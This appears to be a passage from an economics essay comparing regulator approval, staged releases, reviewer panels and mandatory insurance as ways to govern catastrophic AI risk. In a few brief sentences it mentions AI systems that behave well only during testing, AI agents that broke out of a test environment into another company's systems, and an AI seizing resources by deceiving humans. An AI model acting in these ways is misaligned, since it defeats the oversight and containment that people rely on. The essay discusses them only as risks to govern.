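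In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company can see how it uses its precautions from day to day and can examine a model before release, when the findings are most useful. But daily contact may lead the evaluator to adopt the company's view of the risk.

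A company that voluntarily pledges to give an outside evaluator access can still choose the evaluator, set the terms and end the arrangement, unless it signs those powers away. Its leaders can also act on their own risk estimate instead of the evaluator's. If the evaluator puts the yearly risk at 4% and the leaders still believe it is 1%, they can release the system anyway unless someone else has the power to stop them.

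## Approval by reviewers who are more sceptical than the developer

A regulator that can refuse a release can stop it without changing the developer's mind. Liability and taxes change what the developer expects to gain but leave the decision to the developer, so its mistaken beliefs can still affect the outcome. In the $100 billion example, the developer with θ = 1/4 would release a system worth $3 billion a year because it expects the system to cost only $2 billion. A regulator with the reference estimate knows that the system would cost society at least $4 billion a year, and refuses. It would also refuse if θ were 1/2 or 1/100, so it doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

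Refusing some systems doesn't by itself increase the care taken with the systems that the regulator approves. If the system were worth $5 billion a year, the regulator would want it released, but with $2 billion of care instead of the $1 billion the developer would choose under liability. The regulator can make that care a condition of approval. The developer would accept, because it would expect to pay $2 billion for care and $0.5 billion in damages, leaving a profit of $2.5 billion. However, the regulator would have to know which precautions matter and check that the developer takes them, just as it would with a tax that varies with care.

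### A limited release, then a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. If society expects a system to do more good than harm, the regulator lets the developer sell it to everyone immediately. Otherwise, the regulator allows only a test release and caps the number of users. Everyone sees the results, and the regulator then either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. If the test reveals nothing, the original estimate stands and the developer must withdraw the system.

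Suppose a licence is worth $10 per period to each of a million households. Society expects each licence to cause $12 of external harm, while the developer expects $3. Under liability alone, the developer expects to gain $7 per licence and sells to all million households, although society expects to lose $2 per licence.

Suppose a test on 100,000 households would show whether the harm is $4 or $20 per licence, and society thinks the two are equally likely. The regulator approves a full release only if the harm is $4. The developer thinks the harm is a quarter of what society thinks, so even after a $20 result it expects only $5 of harm per licence and wants to keep selling.

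| Policy | First period | Second period if harm is $4 | Second period if harm is $20 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | −2 | +6 | −10 | −4 |
| Ban without a test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then the developer decides under liability | −0.2 | +6 | −10 | −2.2 |
| Test, then the regulator decides | −0.2 | +6 | 0 | +2.8 |

(All figures are society's expected gain in millions of dollars, with the two periods counting equally.)

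The test is valuable only if someone acts on a bad result. When the developer makes the final decision, society would be better off banning the system from the start.

The limit on test users works for the same reason as the refusal. An optimistic developer wants at least as many test users as the regulator does, so it enrols as many as the limit allows, whatever its exact belief. A single tax rate could not produce the same test size across developers with different beliefs. The policy also works when a developer could not pay for the harm, because it takes effect before any harm occurs. But a limit can't make a developer do more than it wants to. A developer more worried than society, which the model excludes, might run too small a test or hold back a good system.

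Regulators already use limited releases elsewhere. In a "regulatory sandbox", a company tests a product on a small number of users under supervision. Guerreiro and colleagues report that the UK's financial regulator introduced sandboxes in 2015, that more than 50 regulators have since followed, and that American and German transport authorities run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. When the paper was first presented, many people thought it implausible that an AI company would deliberately restrict a release to learn about the risks to society, but Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, known as Project Glasswing, as evidence that companies will. Anthropic set those limits itself, however, so Glasswing is closer to the arrangement in the third row of the table than to the one in the fourth.

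### What the result assumes

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that their policy achieves the best possible outcome in their model, but they measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer were instead right that the average harm is $3, each licence would benefit society by $7, and keeping 900,000 households waiting for one period would cost $6.3 million.

The result also requires that a release be reversible. Otherwise, the regulator must decide using only its initial estimate, and in this example it would forbid the system. Reversal is easy when customers use a model on the developer's own computers, but hard once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model), because anyone can copy them. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study cases between these extremes,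 in which a regulator learns about harm only after an activity begins and undoing it is costly. They work out when the regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider. In the licence example, withdrawing after the bad result saves $10 per licence, so it is worthwhile only if reversal costs less than that. A limited release keeps the total cost of reversal small.

The test must also be informative. If it gave the right answer only 80% of the time, expected harm to society after a good result would still be $7.20 per licence, and the average benefit of testing would fall from $3 million to $1.4 million. If it were right less than 62.5% of the time, expected harm would stay above $10 even after a good result, and the test would be useless. A system that behaved well only during testing could defeat the policy.

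For catastrophic risk, a more important assumption in the model is that external harm is proportional to the number of users, so a test on a tenth of the households does a tenth of the harm. This is plausible for fraud or misinformation, but a single user might be enough to start a catastrophe. If the test exposed society to the full $12 million of expected harm while giving its users $1 million of benefits, its net cost would be $11 million, far more than the $3 million it was likely to save. For such risks, the regulator would need evidence from tests that are safe to run before any release, such as having experts look for weaknesses in a secure setting.

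The regulator must know what a licence is worth, calculate the right limit and resist pressure from the companies it regulates. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that dominant companies may shape regulation to suit themselves. If a regulator adopted the developer's estimate of $3, it would approve a full release immediately.

### Who should look for the evidence

A regulator usually depends on others to investigate a system. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) gives a reason to choose an investigator who disagrees with the regulator. In its model, a decision maker consults an adviser who wants the same outcome but starts with a different view of the facts. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence, and can then hide a finding but not falsify it.

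Disagreement gives the adviser two additional reasons to work hard at finding evidence. An adviser who shares the decision maker's view doesn't expect new evidence to shift the decision in any particular direction, while one who disagrees expects it to persuade the decision maker. The decision maker will also suspect a silent adviser of hiding unwelcome findings, so the adviser looks for solid evidence to avoid this.

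Suppose that the regulator's initial estimate of danger is 0 on some scale, that the adviser's is μ, and that the cost of a wrong decision is the square of the error. A finding closes a fraction ρ of the gap between them. If everyone sees the finding, it is worth

V + μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

to the adviser, where V is the value of reducing uncertainty. If V and ρ are both 0.5, a finding is worth 0.5 to an adviser who agrees with the regulator and 1.25 to one whose estimate is 1. The second adviser therefore has two and a half times as much reason to search.

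However, an adviser who disagrees with the decision maker also hides more evidence. A sceptical adviser withholds moderately reassuring findings but discloses very reassuring ones, because these convince even a sceptic. Che and Kartik show that a decision maker should still prefer an adviser who disagrees at least slightly to one who fully agrees. If assessors had to hand over all their results, the regulator could choose stronger sceptics without losing evidence.

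A difference of interests doesn't have the same effect as a difference of opinion. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser searches hardest for evidence when it seems likely to support what the adviser wants. A reviewer who dislikes AI but agrees with the regulator about the facts has no reason to expect the evidence to favour rejection. When everyone can see the findings, this reviewer has no more reason to search than a neutral one.

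An adviser's incentive to gather evidence largely disappears if the adviser also makes the decision, because it has no one to persuade. Similarly, an optimistic developer that controls its own releases has no need to prove that its system is safe. But if it needs a sceptical regulator's approval, its optimism gives it a reason to run tests, because it expects the results to show that the system is safe.

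Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, ask how much control the regulator should have when the developer pays for the research. In their model, the developer and the regulator both see every result. The developer benefits from approval whether or not the product is safe, while the regulator benefits from approving a safe product and loses from approving an unsafe one.

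For example, suppose that approving a safe system gains the public $1 billion and approving an unsafe one costs it $9 billion. Approval is then worthwhile only if the system is at least 90% likely to be safe. Suppose the developer and the regulator both start out thinking this probability is 50%, and the developer may apply only once, at a time of its choosing. It will stop testing and apply as soon as the probability reaches 90%. If testing is free and instant, every safe system gets approved, but so does one unsafe system in nine. The public gains nothing on average, because the expected gain from each approval equals the expected loss. A regulator that committed to a standard close to certainty would avoid both approving unsafe systems and rejecting safe ones.

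In practice, research costs money and takes time, so when early results disappoint, a developer facing a tougher standard gives up sooner, and some safe products never reach the market. A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence tends to ask for too much, because the developer pays for it. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the regulator commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard. If research is costly enough, society does better still when the developer decides when to apply and the regulator can only accept or reject.

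This last result provides little support for leaving catastrophic risks to the developer, because the harm from one mistaken approval could far exceed the expense of many tests. In the model, the developer and the regulator also start with the same belief. An optimistic developer would probably keep testing longer after disappointing results, which would reduce one of the drawbacks of a strict standard. The case for announcing the standard in advance is stronger, since a developer can plan its tests around a fixed standard even if it considers the standard excessive.

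### How many reviewers must agree

A regulator could also ask a panel to decide. Suppose five reviewers judge a system independently, and each wrongly clears an unsafe system 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a safe one 10% of the time. If any reviewer can veto the release, an unsafe system gets through only when all five wrongly clear it, which happens about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But a single wrong rejection blocks a safe system, so the panel blocks about 41% of safe systems (1 − 0.9⁵).

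| Votes needed for approval | Clears an unsafe system, independent errors | Blocks a safe system, independent errors | Clears an unsafe system, errors shared half the time | Blocks a safe system, errors shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 83% | 0.001% | 57% | 5% |
| Three of five (majority) | 16% | 0.9% | 23% | 5% |
| Four of five | 3% | 8% | 17% | 9% |
| Five of five (any reviewer can veto) | 0.2% | 41% | 15% | 25% |

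When one vote is enough for approval, the panel reproduces the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic reviewer decides. Giving each reviewer a veto lets the most pessimistic one decide instead.

The best voting rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If half of the systems under review are unsafe, requiring four of the five votes is better than requiring a majority as long as clearing an unsafe system is more than about half as harmful as blocking a safe one. Requiring all five becomes best only when clearing an unsafe system is about 12 times as harmful. If only one system in ten is unsafe, the two thresholds rise to about 5 times and 104 times. Requiring all five votes, which gives every reviewer a veto, therefore makes sense for a possible catastrophe but not for an ordinary software fault.

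Shared errors change these figures, as they do with competing developers. The last two columns assume that all five reviewers reach the same verdict in half of the cases and judge independently in the rest. The reviewers then clear 15% of unsafe systems under the veto, up from 0.2%, and 23% under majority rule, up from 16%. If they always reached the same verdict, four of the five would be redundant. Adding reviewers from the same companies and research groups may therefore help less than adding one who uses different methods.

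A panel that sets the required level of care also has to decide how much weight to give its most sceptical member. Suppose its members have the same five estimates as the assessors described earlier, from 0.25 to 1.75 times the reference estimate. If the highest estimate determines the required care, the developer will spend $2.6 billion, and society's total cost will be about $4.2 billion a year, compared with $5 billion if the lowest estimate is used. But the most sceptical reviewer would reject any system worth less than $5.3 billion a year, including some that would benefit society. It may therefore be reasonable to give a sceptic's view more weight in setting precautions than in deciding whether to release a system.

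### Drug approval as a precedent

It took serious accidents for the United States to give its drug regulator the power to refuse approval. As Henry and Ottaviani recount, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 penalized companies for adulterating or mislabelling medicines but let them decide when to sell. About 106 people then died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent. In 1938, Congress required companies to submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug, and the agency gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada, a 1962 law strengthened the FDA's control over experimental drugs, and the agency came to set its standard of proof before research began.

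Thalidomide is also the clearest example of harm that a sceptical reviewer prevented. The manufacturer's American partner applied to sell the drug in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked for better safety data and never approved it. Some American children were still born with the same defects because the company had already given the drug to many doctors for a loosely controlled trial, but approval would have harmed many more.

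Approval takes a long time. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, cite an average of twelve years from the start of laboratory and animal testing to FDA approval for drugs, and three to seven years for medical devices. Much of that time goes into research that a careful company would do anyway, so these figures overstate the delay the regulator causes. But patients who might benefit from a drug still have to wait for it.

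Regulators may also delay to protect themselves. People can identify the victims of a drug that the agency should have refused, but they can rarely identify the patients who would have lived if it had approved another drug sooner. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, finds that a regulator who expects others to judge its decisions in hindsight may limit or delay approval even when no new information is coming. A long review is therefore not always thorough. Fixed deadlines for each stage might help, provided that the regulator can still refuse approval when the evidence is insufficient.

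Henry and colleagues compare approval, liability and withdrawal orders, and argue that approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it. In their model, liability discourages reckless experiments when a product brings few benefits beyond its maker's profits. When the wider benefits are large, the regulator should lift liability and approve more readily, so that the company has enough reason to develop the product. AI's wider benefits could support a similar argument, but in the model, harm accumulates while a product is on sale and stops when the regulator withdraws it, which fits a drug with side effects better than a single catastrophe. The model also gives the company and the regulator the same belief about the risk.

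Aircraft certification shows the danger of relying on the manufacturer. Since 2005, the US Federal Aviation Administration has delegated the certification of many components to the industry, and it authorized the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Henry and colleagues suggest that the threat of liability contributes more to aircraft safety than strict approval does, but liability gave Boeing a strong reason to avoid the crashes only to the extent that it foresaw them.

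Approval doesn't have to replace liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval did not protect a drug company from lawsuits under state law, although a year earlier it had largely protected manufacturers of approved medical devices from such lawsuits. Liability would still encourage the developer of an approved AI system to take at least some of the precautions that the reviewer could not check.

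Drug regulators also have better evidence than AI regulators are likely to have. They can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not, and most of a drug's harm falls on the people who take it. An AI reviewer assessing the risk of a catastrophe would have to rely more on judgment, so the choice of reviewer would matter more.

### Who could stop a release in late 2026

The European Commission has had the West's strongest formal power over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on them. It can demand information, evaluate a model and call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion,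 more than the $1 billion a year that the developer with θ = 1/4 expects to gain from the $3 billion system.

However, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it launches a model. Guerreiro and colleagues consider the European approach close to their own policy because the AI Act bans some dangerous uses and provides for sandboxes. But the Act doesn't require general-purpose models to pass through a sandbox, so the Commission can order a withdrawal, as in the second stage of their policy, but without evidence from a compulsory limited release. A withdrawal would also achieve little if the developer had already published the model's weights.

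No American statute requires federal approval before a company releases a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act, which would allow emergency orders, is still a bill, and the Illinois law doesn't require the state's permission for release. A court could order a company to stop, but someone would first have to sue and show that serious harm was likely. The independent assessors in these laws can report a danger but can't veto the release. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests models with developers' cooperation but can't block their release.

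China comes closer to prior approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These checks deal largely with the content a service may produce, so a model could pass them and still pose a catastrophic risk.

Most of these powers apply when a company offers its model to others. A developer may use a model internally for months before then, and the worm described at the start escaped during an internal test. To prevent that kind of accident, a reviewer would need the power to stop training or internal use, as well as release.

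## Mandatory insurance priced by outside underwriters

If the law requires developers to insure against their liability, an outside underwriter estimates each developer's risk and sets the price of covering it. The underwriter can't forbid a release as a regulator can, but it can make the developer pay based on the underwriter's estimate of the risk. Unlike a verifier working for a fee, the underwriter loses money if it sets the price too low.

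### A certain cost in place of an unlikely loss

Suppose that the developer in the $100 billion example must buy cover for the whole harm. The underwriter holds the reference estimate, can see how much the developer spends on care, and charges just enough to meet expected claims. The yearly premium is then $4 billion divided by x. Since the insurer would pay any damages, the developer's own estimate of the risk drops out of its decision, and it minimizes

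x + 4/x.

The developer spends $2 billion on care and $2 billion on the premium, and keeps the $3 billion system off the market. A risk tax based on the regulator's estimate has the same effect, but with mandatory insurance a private company makes the estimate.

A developer with θ = 1/4 would not buy this policy voluntarily. Without insurance, it expects a total cost of $2 billion a year, and with insurance the total would be $4 billion. If it kept spending $1 billion on care, the premium would be $4 billion for cover that it thinks is worth $1 billion. Voluntary insurance would therefore miss the developers whose estimates most need correcting. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research showing that people buy too little insurance against unlikely disasters and that managers share the biases that cause this. Trout expects these biases to be strong in a young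 industry with many confident start-up founders, and concludes that the law probably needs to require insurance. His evidence is about entrepreneurs in general, not AI developers in particular.

The premium must also vary with care. If it were fixed, a fully insured developer would have no financial reason to take precautions, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers often reduce this problem with a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer still pays. But a deductible works poorly on a developer that underestimates its risk. With a fixed premium and a $25 billion deductible, an informed developer would spend $1 billion on care. The developer with θ = 1/4 would spend only $0.5 billion, half what it would have spent without insurance. Its insurer would need to inspect its precautions and adjust the price, or make cover conditional on particular safeguards.

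Insurers base premiums on the damages their customers may have to pay, which can be less than the harm those customers cause. If victims could win damages after only half of all catastrophes, even an accurate premium would leave spending on care at $1.4 billion. An insurer can also save money by helping its customers defeat lawsuits rather than prevent accidents. Trout prefers strict liability partly because it leaves less to dispute in court.

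In the example, negligence works better with insurance than this suggests. Suppose a court reliably enforces a standard of $2 billion in spending on care. A developer that meets the standard owes nothing, so its accurate premium is zero, while one that falls short pays at least $4 billion for care and insurance together. With insurance, even a developer with θ = 1/100 would meet the standard, which it would otherwise ignore. Negligence would still let it release too many systems. Courts also look to common practice, and Trout warns that a single insurer covering every developer could gain by keeping that practice, and therefore the legal standard, low.

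### Shopping for an optimistic underwriter

Underwriters also disagree about risk, and the developer will prefer the one that charges least. Suppose one underwriter puts the risk at half the reference estimate and offers cover for $2 billion divided by x. The developer accepts, spends $1.41 billion on care and runs a yearly risk of 2.8%. Its premium is $1.41 billion, but the cover costs the insurer an average of $2.83 billion a year. Care and insurance together cost the developer only $2.83 billion, so it also releases the $3 billion system. The developer gains almost $0.2 billion a year, the insurer loses $1.4 billion on average, and society loses the difference of about $1.2 billion.

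Weil expects competition to correct such mistakes, because an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. This is convincing for car accidents, where thousands of claims arrive every year. But in the example, the underpriced policy has a 75% chance of running for ten years without a claim. By then the insurer would have collected $14 billion and would probably regard the policy as a success, while insurers that had charged the right price would have lost the business.

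Some underpricing is deliberate. Trout reports that insurers entering a new market may charge too little to win customers and gather claims data. Individual underwriters may also sell cheap cover now and leave the losses to their successors.

Experienced insurers partly protect themselves by charging more when they are unsure of the probability. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, interprets this ambiguity charge as a way to avoid the winner's curse. In the example, doubling the price would exactly offset the optimistic underwriter's error. But if an accurate underwriter did the same, the developer would spend $2.8 billion on care and release only systems worth more than $5.7 billion a year, so some beneficial systems would stay off the market.

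An ambiguity charge, which Weil describes as a tax on opacity, also gives the developer a reason to let outsiders examine its systems. If better tests and wider access persuaded the accurate underwriter to cut its extra charge from 100% to 25% of expected claims, the developer's total cost would fall from $5.7 billion to $4.5 billion a year. It would therefore pay up to $1.2 billion a year for those tests. An optimistic developer should be especially willing to pay, because it expects the results to be reassuring. A developer with private evidence of danger has a reason to keep outsiders out, since full disclosure could cost it more than the ambiguity charge does.

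A developer could also avoid outside underwriters. Many large corporations own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive that shared the parent's belief ratio of 1/4 would charge $1 billion divided by x, and the developer would go back to spending $1 billion on care. The developer would have met a duty to insure without getting anyone else's estimate of the risk. Trout would therefore bar such captives and accept only insurers with a strong financial rating.

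### Losses too large to insure

Trout estimates that no company can buy much more than $20 billion of cover for accidents and liability, even by combining several policies. A catastrophe could cost far more. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

Suppose the developer can insure only $25 billion of the $100 billion harm and victims can never collect the rest. An accurate premium is $1 billion divided by x, so the developer spends $1 billion on care and the yearly risk is 4%. A developer with ample assets would have to pay for the uninsured harm itself, but it would weigh that cost by its own estimate of the risk. The table shows the result for a developer with θ = 1/4 when the underwriter is accurate.

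| Cover | Who pays for the remaining harm | Care ($bn a year) | Actual chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Developer | 1 | 4% |
| $2bn | Developer | 1.03 | 3.9% |
| $20bn | Developer | 1.26 | 3.2% |
| $25bn | Nobody | 1 | 4% |
| $100bn | No harm remains | 2 | 2% |

Trout proposes a minimum of roughly $2 billion in coverage for the leading developers. The price of such a policy would, by itself, lead a developer to spend only about $30 million more a year on care. The case for the policy therefore rests mainly on what else an insurer might do, such as inspecting the developer, requiring safeguards and paying for safety research.

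A larger policy is little help if the insurer is itself judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full claim. An insurer with $25 billion of capital can lose at most $25 billion, even if it has promised to pay $100 billion. It can therefore break even by charging $1 billion divided by x, while a rival with enough capital to pay the full $100 billion would have to charge four times as much. The developer would buy the cheaper policy and spend $1 billion on care. Weil accepts that, for the most extreme risks, insurers have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

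Financial regulation limits how much an insurer can promise. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. In the example, the yearly risk is 2% even with the best care, so an insurer that estimated it correctly would have to hold capital against the catastrophe. An insurer that estimated it at 0.4% might not have to. Regulators and rating agencies test insurers' finances, and could catch this mistake if they understood AI risk well enough to question the estimate.

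Weil responds to the problem of uninsurable losses by arguing that the precautions that prevent them also prevent smaller, insurable ones. Suppose that the developer's system also causes ten smaller accidents for every catastrophe, each costing $5 billion, and that the same care prevents both. With cover of $25 billion for each event, an accurate premium would be $3 billion divided by x. The developer would spend $1.7 billion on care, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall to 2.3%. That spending is well above $1 billion but still below the best level, which the smaller accidents raise to $2.4 billion. This resembles damages for near misses, except that insurers can learn to price the smaller accidents from experience.

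How much insurance against ordinary accidents reduces catastrophic risk depends on how far the precautions against the two overlap. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil notes that weakened safeguards and failed containment would also contribute to the gravest scenarios. An insurer that paid for such break-ins would want better containment, which would reduce both kinds of risk. But claims from ordinary accidents would give an insurer little reason to look for a system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage.

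### Boilers, reactors and cyberattacks

Insurers have sometimes become effective safety inspectors. Weil cites boilers and pressure vessels, for which insurers built the inspection systems, and electrical goods. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned and so needed honest tests of a dangerous new technology. Insurers covering rare AI catastrophes would lack two advantages that these earlier insurers had: accidents happened often enough to expose a careless insurer, and an inspector could see much of what made the equipment dangerous.

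Nuclear power is a closer precedent. No insurer would cover the first commercial reactors until the US government intervened. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers pooled their capital to cover the industry, and the government promised to pay for part of the harm beyond what they could cover. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the compulsory liability insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on the results. It had no past reactor meltdowns to learn from, so it had to study how an accident might happen.

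America's nuclear industry was already insured when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, though nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without that insurance. Afterwards, the owners of America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute and uses the Institute's inspections in setting premiums. According to Trout, the Institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing its board and the federal regulator warnings that the company had ignored.

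Trout describes the result as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but insurance was not the only cause. A federal regulator could revoke a plant's licence, and the threat of stricter rules kept the owners cooperating. NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, so members have more reason to be careful than if accidents harmed only other people. The owners also acted after an accident had shown them the danger, whereas insurance for AI would have to influence developers that had not yet had such a shock.

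Cyber insurance has a more disappointing record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), where they doubt that insurance can make AI safe. Trout is more hopeful but cites their work on several of the difficulties. Insurers have sometimes found it cheaper to help customers escape liability than to prevent breaches. Attackers also keep changing their methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Decades after cyber insurance was first sold, most policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, although customers want more cover. Still, Trout finds that cyber insurers have priced the risk reasonably well overall, and that a few large ones invest heavily in modelling and prevention.

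Like cyber risk, AI risk changes quickly and includes deliberate misuse. Like nuclear power, AI has a few large customers for insurance, so an insurer can afford to inspect each one closely. Research on pollution insurance also suggests that insurers put more effort into managing large risks. In the studies that Trout reviews, insurance for small, frequent leaks sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance for rarer disasters such as oil spills appeared to reduce harm. But without insurance, companies at risk of such disasters may have been careless because they couldn't pay for the damage, so the studies don't establish that insurers correct mistaken beliefs.

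Trout also compares how well insurers have priced different catastrophes. They did fairly well with nuclear accidents and with the effect of pandemics on life insurance, because they knew those dangers existed even though they couldn't measure them precisely. They suffered ruinous losses from the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and from business closures during COVID-19, because they had not seriously considered either possibility. If Trout is right, underwriters are most useful for dangers that someone has already described, even if the probability is uncertain.

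### Making insurers act as verifiers

Weil's main proposal would add an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, as it already does for other kinds of insurance. Insurers would assess the technology themselves or hire an independent verifier, who would answer to the insurer instead of the developer.

Each policy would last a year and cover all of the developer's operations instead of a single model. The insurer would set the premium from things it can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer releases the model. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. This answers the objection that AI changes too quickly to insure, provided the insurer learns of the changes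 in time.

Because premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would keep public oversight of risks that the premium leaves out. Disclosure would help outsiders spot an underwriter whose estimates were consistently lower than everyone else's. Liability for false statements might do less, since an overly optimistic underwriter could truthfully say that it believed its estimate.

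Trout's 2024 proposal follows nuclear law more closely. It would make developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have, and nobody else would be liable for them. It would also cap this liability and require developers to insure against it. Trout argues that the cap keeps premiums affordable, and that raising it far above $200 billion would probably discourage AI development without making developers more careful. A $200 billion cap would not affect the running example, where the harm is $100 billion. But Trout later judged only $20 billion insurable, so the developer would have to pay most of a very large claim itself, and its own beliefs about the risk would still affect how careful it is.

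In his 2025 article, Trout argues for a narrow duty to insure, with high coverage limits. Only a few frontier developers would have to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, but insurers could not exclude attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. He contrasts this with requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Under that broader duty, insurers would probably compete for business and correct their prices only after claims came in, which is reasonable for chatbot errors but dangerous for catastrophes.

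Trout thinks the narrow duty could lead insurers to pool their capital in one specialist company. That company could afford inspections and safety research that, in a competitive market, would also benefit rival insurers. It would also stop developers from shopping for the most optimistic underwriter. However, a monopoly could overcharge, and it would have no competitor to expose a mistaken estimate. Trout suggests regulating its premiums or letting the developers own the insurer.

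### Letting developers insure one another

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) describe a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* uses the Philadelphia Contributionship as a model. Benjamin Franklin founded this mutual in 1752 to insure houses against fire, and it encouraged people to build in brick.

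All three have a commercial interest in the subject. Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures and certifies AI agents, and Trout works there. According to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026), he completed the underlying research before joining, and the company did not pay for it.

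Whether a mutual corrects an optimistic developer depends on the beliefs of the other members. Suppose the five developers from the earlier example, whose belief ratios average 1, set premiums using that average. The company with a ratio of 0.25 would then pay a premium based on the group's estimate of the risk instead of its own, and with full cover it would double its spending on care to $2 billion. If all five had a ratio of 0.25, the mutual would charge a quarter of the right premium and would not correct any of them. The members would also need to share sensitive information with competitors, and antitrust law might limit their cooperation on safety.

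Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another way a mutual might form. Under shared residual liability, every developer would have to contribute when one of them caused more harm than it could pay for. Developers would then have a reason to monitor one another and might set up a mutual, as many large American law firms have done. Trout is doubtful because American reactor owners came under a similar rule in 1975 and formed their mutual only after Three Mile Island. Contributions were due only after an accident, so owners who thought an accident unlikely had little reason to act. An insurance premium avoids this weakness because it is due before any accident.

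### Selling the risk to investors

Financial markets could provide cover that insurers won't. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds like those that reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) use for hurricanes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a specified AI catastrophe happened, the entity would use the money to pay claims and the investors would lose it. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond ended. Because the investors pay in beforehand, no one's bankruptcy could leave the promised money unpaid.

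Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year plus a charge for uncertainty of four to six times that, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five leading developers each paid about $10 million, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if the law required developers to take part.

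Because the developer would pay five to seven times the expected loss, a small bond would have more influence than its size suggests, but the effect would still be modest. If the developer with θ = 1/4 had all $500 million of cover to itself, and its payments rose and fell with its actual risk, it would increase its spending on care from $1 billion to about $1.05–1.07 billion.

The payments could reflect a developer's care only if someone measured it. Reti and Weil would base part of the price on an independent index of each developer's safety, much as lenders use credit ratings. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he too has a commercial interest. The index would have to avoid the conflicts of interest that discredited credit ratings. There would also be a selection problem among investors, because those who thought the risk lowest would be the keenest to buy, while sceptics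 could stay away. Reti and Weil suggest that a failure to sell the bonds would be a useful warning. A successful sale would be weaker evidence of safety, since a few optimists could supply the $500 million needed.

The event that triggers payment is also hard to define. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow, and one reader objected that no courts would remain after the worst catastrophes. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but another reader asked what would count as control if the AI had deceived or recruited a human owner. A catastrophe would also probably cause AI shares to fall, so investors who already owned them might want an even higher return.

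### A state insurer and estimates without insurance

If private capital can't cover the largest losses, the state could charge developers for them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for every training run above a certain size, based on the expected cost of disasters too large to insure. The state could charge for the risk of human extinction even though it could not compensate anyone for it. The scheme is therefore a risk tax as well as insurance, and the limit on insurable losses does not weaken its effect on developers.

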